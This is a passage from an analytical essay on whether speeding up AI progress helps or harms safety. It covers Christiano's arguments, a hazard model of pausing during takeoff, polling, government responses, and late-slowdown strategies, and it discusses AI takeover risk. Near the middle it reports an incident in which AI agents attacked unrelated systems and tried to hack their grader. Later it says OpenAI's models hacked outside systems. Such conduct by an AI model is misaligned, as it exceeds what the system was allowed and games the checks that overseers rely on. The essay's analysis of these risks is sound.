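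The difference can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose the value of a year rises at a steady percentage rate, from 1 unit now to 10 units at the arrival date. An average year is worth (10 − 1)/ln 10, or about 3.9 units. If the returned time is spread evenly, a speed-up with a pass-through of 0.5 still gains almost one early year. With a pass-through of 0.8, the gain of one early year in the table becomes a loss of about 0.2 early years.

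### When speed-ups turned from good to bad

Christiano thought faster progress probably changed from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, in 2020. Before then, a year of preparation was worth very little, because few people worked on safety and they had no systems that showed the risks. He thought that if GPT-3 had arrived in 2010, the world would have had more time to respond to the danger and would have done more good safety research. Conjecture agreed there was a turning point but placed it at GPT-2, a year earlier.

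Under the rule, the turning point comes when a current year is worth more than 1 − *p* late years, or half a late year with Christiano's pass-through of 0.5. In his view, preparation time had become valuable enough by 2020 that losing a year of it outweighed the benefit of getting back six better months.

He thought it fairly likely that he would later decide he had been wrong about this, and that really good safety work had begun only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks. In that case, work done in 2023 might have mattered so little that faster progress that year was good on balance. But if dangerous AI was very close, speeding up in 2023 could be much worse than he had estimated.

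### Which work needed recent models

Amodei's view of 2023 supports the possibility that Christiano raised. His main example of what recent models can reveal is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, without being asked, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

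People could have imagined such behaviour in 2023, but models then could not act coherently enough on their own to display it. The incident is therefore good evidence that some problems become visible only late. It is weaker evidence that late research is much more productive, because researchers who have seen a failure must still work out how to prevent it.

RLHF is the best example of early work that lasted. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, and he and his colleagues at OpenAI got it to work in 2017. Before that, most researchers he spoke to thought that training AI with expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in its deeper problems. Later proposals such as debate and recursive reward modelling build directly on RLHF. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge which is right. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants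 help people evaluate work that is too difficult for them to check alone. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* describes both as plausible ways to align AI that is somewhat more capable than people.

Even work on RLHF had to wait for better models, though. In mid-2017 Christiano tried it on an older type of language model, and the results did not look promising enough to scale up. He hoped to finish a better version in the first half of 2018, but his colleagues completed it in 2019.

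Christiano also thought that much of the older alignment research dealt with problems that RLHF already solves, and would have been necessary only if RLHF had needed an impractical amount of human feedback. So a few early ideas turned out to be very useful, and much of the rest did not. This fits his guess that most early work was at most a tenth as valuable as late work, but that the average gap was smaller because a few successes raise the average.

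### Work that takes years

Some preparation cannot be done quickly at the end. If a research programme needs five years because each result depends on the one before, ten times as many people will not finish it in six months. The same is true of building institutions that governments trust, or of negotiating a treaty. For such work, the number of years left matters more than how capable AI is during those years. A late year is worth no more than an early one, so *r* is 1, and every speed-up with a positive pass-through is a loss.

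Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that aligning superintelligence is work of this kind. Eli Lifland is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. He and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. They do not expect researchers to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even if AI speeds up the research. Amodei's claim that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk may still be true, because a greatly reduced risk could still be far from small.

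Improving computer security also takes time, and it can be done without studying nearly dangerous AI. Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, said as a private citizen that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), the intruders had enough access to copy most of the companies' work on algorithms. Christiano thought fixing this would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. He also told Patel that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough for people to notice a process going wrong and respond properly.

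An extra year in 2023 could have gone towards all of this, so Amodei was too quick to conclude that there was little to do with more time. But more time helps only if someone uses it, and the companies still lack the security three years later.

Some people would pause AI development only at the last possible moment. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a plan in which companies that take alignment seriously and are ahead of their rivals stop just short of superintelligence. They would then use up their lead on safety research, with help from the most advanced AI they could get. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can arrange a global pause in time. The danger is that the companies would be running nearly superintelligent systems throughout their own pause.

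### A model of the takeoff period

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model that weighs what a lab learns during a pause against the danger of waiting. The model covers the takeoff period, which runs from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months in the model, and there is a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Both numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

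Let *F* be the ability of the best model, which rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and let *S* be the stock of safety knowledge. The monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

Here *h* is the state hazard of having a model of that ability in use, and *k* is the step hazard of advancing to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion, so raising *S* by about 0.69 halves the total hazard. The cumulative hazard *H* is the sum of the hazard over all months, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an *H* of 1.386.

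Now suppose that a lab stops improving its models for a month, carries on with safety research, and then follows its original path a month late. The research adds an amount *m* to safety knowledge, which removes roughly that fraction of the hazard still ahead. If the hazard still ahead is *A*, the month's research saves about *mA*. But the current model stays in use for an extra month, which adds its state hazard *w*. The net value of the month is therefore

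mA − w.

At the start of the takeoff period, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002, because the first model is not very dangerous. A month's pause then reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by about three percentage points. Under Gan's formulas, this effect changes quickly if the pause comes later.

| Month when the pause starts | Later hazard removed (*mA*) | Hazard of waiting (*w*) | Net saving |
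|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A month of preparation is worth almost as much six months into the takeoff period as at the start. Its value then falls steeply and turns negative at month 15.9. Ability rises slowly for a year, then covers the upper half of its range in the last three months, which also contain three quarters of the danger. By month 17 the current model is so dangerous that keeping it running for another month does more harm than a month of research can undo. Less danger also remains for new knowledge to reduce.

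How long pausing helps depends on what the lab does with its chips. If it moves the chips it was using to improve its models into safety research, it learns about 2.2 times as fast. A month at the start then saves 0.255, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If the lab uses all its chips to serve customers, it still learns something from watching its models in use, but pausing becomes harmful after month 14.8.

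### When waiting to pause pays off

These figures assume that safety research is equally productive throughout and that what researchers learn about early models applies fully to later ones. Christiano's argument casts doubt on both. Gan relaxed these assumptions for a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its research chips to safety work. In the table, a fall of 60 percentage points means the probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to 15 percent.

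| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that survives to the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

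Higher productivity alone does not justify waiting, because most of the increase comes when the models are already dangerous. If half of the early knowledge is lost, waiting two months is best, but the benefit is only 0.03 of a percentage point. A later pause is clearly better only when productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost. Even then, waiting nine months lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

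The best starting date for a pause also depends on the length of the takeoff period. If the period lasts 36 months instead of 18, losing half of the early knowledge is enough to move the best starting date to month 21.3. The main version of the model assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger continues, late pauses look better, because knowledge gained near the end can still reduce the risk that follows.

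### A pause that teaches nothing

In the model, a pause can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything. The supply of chips keeps growing while the lab waits, so the lab can work faster when it resumes and spends less time with each dangerous AI system along the way. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of cumulative hazard during the wait but reduces later hazard by 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls by almost five percentage points.

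The risk that a pause avoids hardly depends on when the pause starts, but the risk added by waiting grows as the current model becomes more dangerous. The two are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8. A pause that yields no new knowledge lowers overall risk if it starts before then and raises it if it starts later.

Slowing down steadily has the opposite effect. If the lab cuts the share of its chips it uses to improve its models from 50 percent to 7.7 percent, the takeoff period lasts 30 months. The lab then spends longer with each dangerous model, and if safety research achieves nothing, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points.

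The benefit of an empty pause depends on Gan's assumption that moving to a stronger model is equally dangerous at any speed, which many people who worry about overhangs would reject. If making the same advance quickly is more dangerous than making it slowly, catching up after a pause could add more risk than the pause removes.

### How far to trust the numbers

The numbers in the model are judgements, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan assumed that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. He chose this figure so that a year's pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, which was the AI Futures Project's guess for a system of strict safety rules. The model therefore cannot be evidence that a year's pause works that well, and its more useful results are about timing.

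Other forecasts of the danger are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and AI researchers in surveys typically give 5 to 10 percent. A lower total risk makes every month of pause less valuable. But it shrinks *A* and *w* in the same proportion, so the turning point stays at month 15.9 if safety research is as productive as before.

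The productivity of safety research matters more. In one exercise, Gan asked whether a regulator could promise both to keep the total hazard below about 0.05 a month and to delay no level of ability by more than a year. No policy can do both if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as he assumed. At 0.69 times, one policy that works is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow the original path, with all the spare chips still used for safety. Under that policy, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

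Early months are worth the most in the model, but this does not contradict Christiano. The model starts when AI can already automate software engineering, years after the 2023 systems that Christiano called "now", so even its first month belongs to the late period in his argument.

The same formula can connect the two. In 2023, standing still carried almost no hazard and all the danger lay ahead, so the value of a month depended almost entirely on *m*. If a month of safety research in 2023 produced a tenth as much lasting protection as a month at the start of the takeoff period, it would have reduced cumulative hazard by about 0.012 instead of 0.117, which makes *r* about ten. On these assumptions, preparation time becomes more valuable until roughly the start of the takeoff period, stays valuable for about a year, and then quickly becomes harmful.

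This changes how the break-even rule applies. Late time is worth ten early years only if it comes before or early in the takeoff period. If an early speed-up returns six months that all fall at the very end, when the most dangerous models are already running, those months could add to the risk.

### How much later is left

Some forecasters think the takeoff period is about to begin. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, which is the end of the takeoff period in Gan's model.

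Three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecaster in the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November.

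They then estimated the date in several ways. Most simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. When they adjusted their full model to match the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

The group has changed its mind before. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at only about 65 percent of the pace in their "AI 2027" scenario. They later raised that figure to 75 percent. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028.

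These changes are a reason to treat any one date with caution, but recent forecasts have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Of the groups he compared, the general public and people with excellent records in forecasting world events underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they did so only slightly.

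Christiano also thinks little time is left. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells 2026) records that by a takeover he meant AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and even the US president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American military. A week later he told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies did not slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed.

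By November 2026 Christiano wanted the companies to immediately stop improving their training algorithms until their security could prevent theft. This is consistent with his more relaxed view of speed-ups in 2023. If the arrival date is only a year away, the pass-through is close to 1. Preparation done now is already late preparation, so *r* is also close to 1, and a speed-up loses valuable time and recovers almost none of it.

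Others expect dangerous AI later. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right, about fourteen years remain in which slower progress could offset a speed-up, and Christiano's 2023 calculation still applies.

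## Whether visible progress brings public attention and a useful response

Extra time before dangerous AI arrives helps only if people use it to prepare, and few people prepare for a danger they don't believe in. Early visible progress is supposed to solve this problem. Capable systems reach the public, people revise their beliefs about AI, institutions act, and their actions lower the risk. Any of these steps can fail. People might enjoy an impressive system without worrying about it, or worry while their governments do nothing. A government might also take AI seriously and decide to build the technology before its rivals do.

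OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so there are now four years of evidence on each step.

### The gap before ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, language models were better than most people realised. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 since 2020, but through an interface for software developers. By the spring of 2022, developers could also use an improved version that followed instructions. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that the later improvements in the model were modest, and he thought the presentation mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users and made it easy to access.

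Other readers' experiences differed. One, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for about a year, noticed a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to the spring 2022 version, but a much less clear one after that. Another was unimpressed by the spring version in small Turing tests (conversations that test whether a machine can pass for a person), but thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. So the surprise was partly due to a real improvement, but for months developers had already been able to use much of what amazed the public.

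Christiano thought that bringing a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week did no major harm and might be beneficial, because so few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018 that losing a week of their work mattered little. He did not defend the release itself, and allowed that a reasonable person could call it a "really destructive decision by OpenAI".

Whether an earlier awakening helps depends on what else it speeds up. If the awakening comes *a* months sooner and the arrival date comes *pa* months sooner, the time between them grows by (1 − *p*)*a* months. Institutions also need time to respond. If the awakening comes 72 months before the arrival date and a useful response takes 60 months, the response is in place for the last 12 months.

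| Case | Awakening to arrival | Months with the response in place |
|---|---|---|
| Original path | 72 months | 12 |
| Awakening 6 months earlier, *p* = 0.5 | 75 months | 15 |
| Awakening 6 months earlier, *p* = 1.5 | 69 months | 9 |

In the last case, attention attracts so much money that the arrival date moves earlier by more than the awakening did, so the earlier awakening leaves less time to respond and does harm. If the response takes 80 months instead of 60, it comes too late in all three cases.

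### What people came to believe

The longest useful record of American opinion on AI comes from a survey question about whether its growing use in daily life makes people more excited, more concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) repeats this question from earlier surveys, though the 2021 wording was slightly different.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
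|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The December 2022 survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's release, and concern had barely changed since the year before. Less than eight months later, concern was 14 points higher. Concern has stayed at that level for three years, while AI went from writing short passages of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. So people reacted strongly once, but much greater progress afterwards hardly changed their answers to this question.

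Other opinions have continued to shift. In the same Pew surveys, the share of adults expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put support for more regulation at 66 percent, up six points in less than a year, and support for less at 12 percent.

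Most Americans also think AI is developing too quickly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64 percent of adults held this view, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 people in late September. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast", with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans doing so.

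Small changes in wording can change survey results a lot. To allow for this, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys that asked about AI in different ways. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. When pollsters offered a middle answer, many people chose it, and as few as 9 percent gave a positive one.

Roser also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 38 percent of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. These figures are weaker evidence of public alarm than they may seem, because the pollsters raised the idea themselves and people can be somewhat concerned about a possibility without expecting it. Still, a majority of Americans say they take the danger seriously when asked.

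Fear of losing control of AI competes with many other worries. About eight in ten adults want the government to make human control of AI a high priority, but *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about as many want it to protect workers. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) describes an October 2026 Pew survey in which negative expectations about AI's effects on the environment and schools rose sharply. Politicians could respond to those worries with rules for classrooms and power bills without reducing the risk of losing control of AI. Limits on data centres, though, might slow AI by restricting computing power, even if voters demanded them out of concern about electricity.

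People have also been slower to revise their beliefs about the speed of AI progress than their feelings about AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Expectations still lagged behind progress more than three years after ChatGPT's release, which fits Todd's comparison of forecasts with later progress.

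### What governments did

Governments first responded in 2023. Eleven months after ChatGPT came out, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which covered dangers from fraud to national security threats and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Britain set up an AI taskforce with an initial £100 million, held an international summit on AI safety that November, and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The United States, which like Britain had no such body before ChatGPT, announced its own institute the same week.

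Much of the American response did not last. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. That July his administration published a plan for "global AI dominance". Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote in its introduction that "The AI race is America's to win". The government had clearly noticed how important AI was, and responded by trying to speed up its development.

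California and New York, by contrast, passed laws that require AI developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and Illinois followed in 2026. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that led to a federal scheme for examining new models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that a group led by the National Security Agency was to work out how developers would give the government access to the models for up to thirty days before release.

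Trump's position shifted unevenly during the autumn of 2026, as he came to accept that AI needed some management but still opposed strong laws. On 14 September he dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He also rejected the slowdown that some company leaders had begun to request, because he thought China would gain from it. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

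The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, reflects the same attitude. ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI.) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that commits the companies to "four layers of controls and auditing": internal controls, internal audits, external audits, and oversight by their boards.

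The Accord's commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding". Basu says the Accord makes industry self-regulation the official answer to a series of alarming safety failures. It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force. Dario Amodei signed the Accord for Anthropic but said it was only "a start".

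Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies agreed in December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before the standards are final.

The public favors more AI regulation by more than five to one, but the response has been weak. One reason is that dissatisfied voters have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Navigator Research also found that AI remains less important to voters than inflation and the economy. A politician who ignores their views on AI may therefore lose few votes.

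A growing partisan divide over AI risk could make any response less stable. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans consider the risks of AI very serious. If only one party supports regulation, the other can undo it after winning an election, as happened to Biden's executive order on AI.

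### Money and competitors

Companies reacted to ChatGPT much faster than governments did. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, and Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine the next day. Biden's executive order on AI came almost nine months later.

A critic of Christiano had already described this problem in January 2023. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, mainly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano objected at first that many other things had also attracted investors, including GPT-3 and OpenAI's existence. He was willing to accept the figure once the critic explained that it meant adding 2 to 5 percent to total AI investment of $200 to 500 billion a year. Both men estimated that the effect on the arrival date was a matter of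 weeks.

The critic worried about the number of competitors as well as the money. Google and Microsoft seemed less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, and the critic expected regulation to be much harder once two such large companies were committed to AI. Another reader thought regulation might become easier. Large companies often support rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't, and a sudden wave of AI breakthroughs could worry ordinary people and make them more supportive of regulation.

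Each of them was partly right. Anthropic backed the state disclosure laws, and six large companies, including Google, signed the Accord. But while the signatories accepted audits, they still decided for themselves what to build and release.

In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was discussing a share sale that would value it at about $29 billion. By September 2026 the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion of new funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, nearly fifty times as much. The number of people working on AI safety grew much less, from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, according to Stephen McAleese's estimates. Valuations and headcounts measure different things, and much of OpenAI's rise is due to products that people pay for. Even so, visible progress has attracted far more resources to building AI than to safety research.

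Warnings about AI, like AI products, can lead to the founding of new AI companies. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had publicly described advanced AI as a threat to humanity before they helped to found OpenAI in 2015. Staff who left OpenAI, partly over safety concerns, founded Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI. People who had warned about AI helped to found three of the six companies that signed the Accord.

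People who found AI laboratories despite worrying about the risks usually argue that others would have built advanced AI anyway, and that it is better to have worried people among the leaders. Google and Meta would certainly have been in the field without them. But while alerting people to the risks early may make some more cautious, it may also lead some of the most capable to start another laboratory.

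### What ChatGPT caused

Much of what happened after November 2022 would have happened without ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release, though legislators later added duties for general-purpose models. Public concern rose between December 2022 and August 2023, but in those months people also saw GPT-4, the open letter calling for a pause, and a statement in which leading researchers and company heads compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Pew figures cannot separate the effect of using a chatbot from that of hearing experts say they were frightened.

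Christiano thought GPT-4 would have closed the gap if ChatGPT had not. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, so on his view ChatGPT brought the awakening forward by about that long. He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long, instead of counting all the investment that followed.

If Google and Microsoft would have started racing in the summer of 2023 even without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT is less responsible for the race, but it also deserves less credit for the public's concern. Britain would probably still have set up its safety institute, just a few months later.

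The timing of ChatGPT's release might have had larger effects if it changed who joined the race. The critic thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference, for instance by drawing in companies that would otherwise have held back. The free chat interface may also have mattered more than the model, in which case GPT-4 would have needed a similar product to make the same impression. Nobody can check either possibility, but both are reasons to doubt that ChatGPT only shifted events by fifteen weeks.

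### Whether institutions wait for harm

In 2023, governments showed that they can act on AI before a disaster. ChatGPT had hurt few people when Britain set up its AI Safety Institute and President Biden signed his executive order on AI. But these measures were mostly meant to gather information, and a new president could easily reverse Biden's order.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) gives an insider's account of why governments did not do more. He writes that people who judged AI by what it could do in 2023 and 2024 saw it as something like the latest consumer app, and that it was hard to persuade most policymakers that it needed more than a hands-off approach. He thinks the evidence became "undeniable" only in the months before the essay, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that leading models could seriously threaten computer security, including that of banks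 and critical infrastructure.

If he is right, policymakers responded to a specific ability to do damage. They needed more than a general sense that AI was powerful, but less than a catastrophe. The Accord followed something worse, as OpenAI's models had begun hacking outside systems. Basu mentions a New York Times report that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier, despite four years of public attention.

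This weakens the case for early speed. If impressive but harmless systems bring only studies and voluntary promises, showing them to the public sooner gains little. An early "warning shot" would help, meaning an accident serious enough to force a response but small enough to survive. Faster progress may bring such an accident sooner, but that helps only if it also leaves more time between the accident and the arrival of AI that could cause a catastrophe. When models improve very quickly, a model that causes a frightening accident may come only months before one that causes a catastrophe.

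Amodei does not think governments should have passed strict laws in 2023. Nobody knew then exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so early rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure first, hoping the information would make better laws possible later.

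By June 2026 Amodei wanted binding rules modelled on those for aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release it judged too dangerous. The Accord signed three months later has outside auditors but leaves the companies to police themselves. Amodei's company might gain from strict rules if smaller rivals found them harder to meet, though it would also be among the first to have a release blocked.

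He judged that even the more willing policymakers of 2026 were at least a year behind the technology. How much that matters depends on when advanced AI arrives. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably surpass the best human researchers in 2027, a law that comes a year late could take effect after the takeoff period has begun. If Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation is closer to the truth, governments had about seventeen years to respond after AI gained their attention in 2023, and a one-year delay would do little harm.

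## Whether a slowdown can be saved for later

If preparation is most valuable shortly before superintelligence arrives, the obvious plan is to move quickly now and slow down at the end. In the version Scott Alexander described, the leading companies would stop just short of superintelligence and use the time their lead gives them for safety research. They would need a lead, a way to agree on when to start, and the will to hold back a model that might earn them a fortune.

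Critics expect at least one of these to be missing when the time comes, and want governments to agree on a halt well before then. Events in 2026 tested parts of both positions.

### How long a lead lasts

The AI Futures Project estimates that the front-runner's main rival is four to eight months behind, meaning the rival's best AI is about as capable as the front-runner's was that long ago. If the front-runner stopped, though, the rival would need about a year to catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan explains how both estimates can be right. The rival advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the front-runner has worked out. As the gap closes, there is less to pick up, so the rival slows down.

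Suppose the rival's own research adds a fixed amount *a* to its ability each month, and copying closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap *G*. The time it needs to catch a front-runner that has stopped is then

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

The term *δG/a* compares copying with original research at the moment the front-runner stops. Given a catch-up time of 12 months, Gan calculates how much the rival must have been copying. The same formula gives the time the rival would need to catch up if copying ended when the front-runner stopped.

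| How far behind the rival is | Share of its progress that comes from copying | Catch-up time with copying | Catch-up time without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 12 months | 67 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 12 months | 29 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 12 months | 19 months |

No country could stop all copying, since rivals can read published papers and study released models. But the last column shows how much of a lead depends on keeping secrets. Christiano reported that unsophisticated intruders had got inside OpenAI and Anthropic. This is bad news for anyone who plans to slow down late, because the companies may have less of a lead than they think.

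A lead is also hard to save for later. If the front-runner advances at a steady speed *v*, the gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/*δ*, where *a* is the rival's speed without copying and *δ* is the rate at which copying closes the gap. At that point, the rival gains as much from copying as the front-runner gains from its faster progress. Going faster widens the gap only up to that limit, while slowing down starts to shrink it immediately, which leaves less time for a full stop later.

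The front-runner can still slow down a lot before the rival passes it. In Gan's full model, where AI speeds up AI research, the rival's own research runs at only 13 percent of the front-runner's full speed when both have equally capable models. The front-runner normally uses half its computing power to build stronger models, but it could stay ahead with less than 1 percent. But if it used only 0.5 percent, the rival would overtake it after about 20 months.

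A country that slows down alone can still make the world less safe. Gan tested a cap on the monthly risk that the front-runner's laboratories may take, and a required delay before they use new models in their own research. Both measures lowered the chance that the front-runner would cause a catastrophe, but raised the chance that somebody would. Like a late slowdown by one country, they slow the front-runner mostly near the end of the race, when AI is very capable and a rival that does less safety research can catch up.

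Computing power also affects how long a lead lasts. In Gan's model, a rival six months behind the front-runner but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Americans who fear that China will overtake them therefore have a strong reason to deny it advanced chips.

### Whether anyone would brake in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long studied the dangers of superintelligence, think a late slowdown would fail even with a long lead. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays far more than the last, except the top one, which kills everybody. Nobody knows which rung is the top, so a climber can't plan to stop just below it. Even if one climber stops early, the others still have a strong incentive to continue.

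They want an international treaty before anyone gets close. It would require monitoring of every sizeable collection of advanced chips and ban research that makes AI more efficient. They suggest a monitoring threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. A limit on chips alone would not achieve their aim, since about half of the innovations Barnett examined could have come from projects with no more than eight H100s.

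Gan's results on early and late pauses give the ladder argument some support, because a company that waited until the danger was unmistakable could pause so late that pausing does harm. But the results favour pausing at the start of the takeoff period, which is later than Yudkowsky and Soares would stop.

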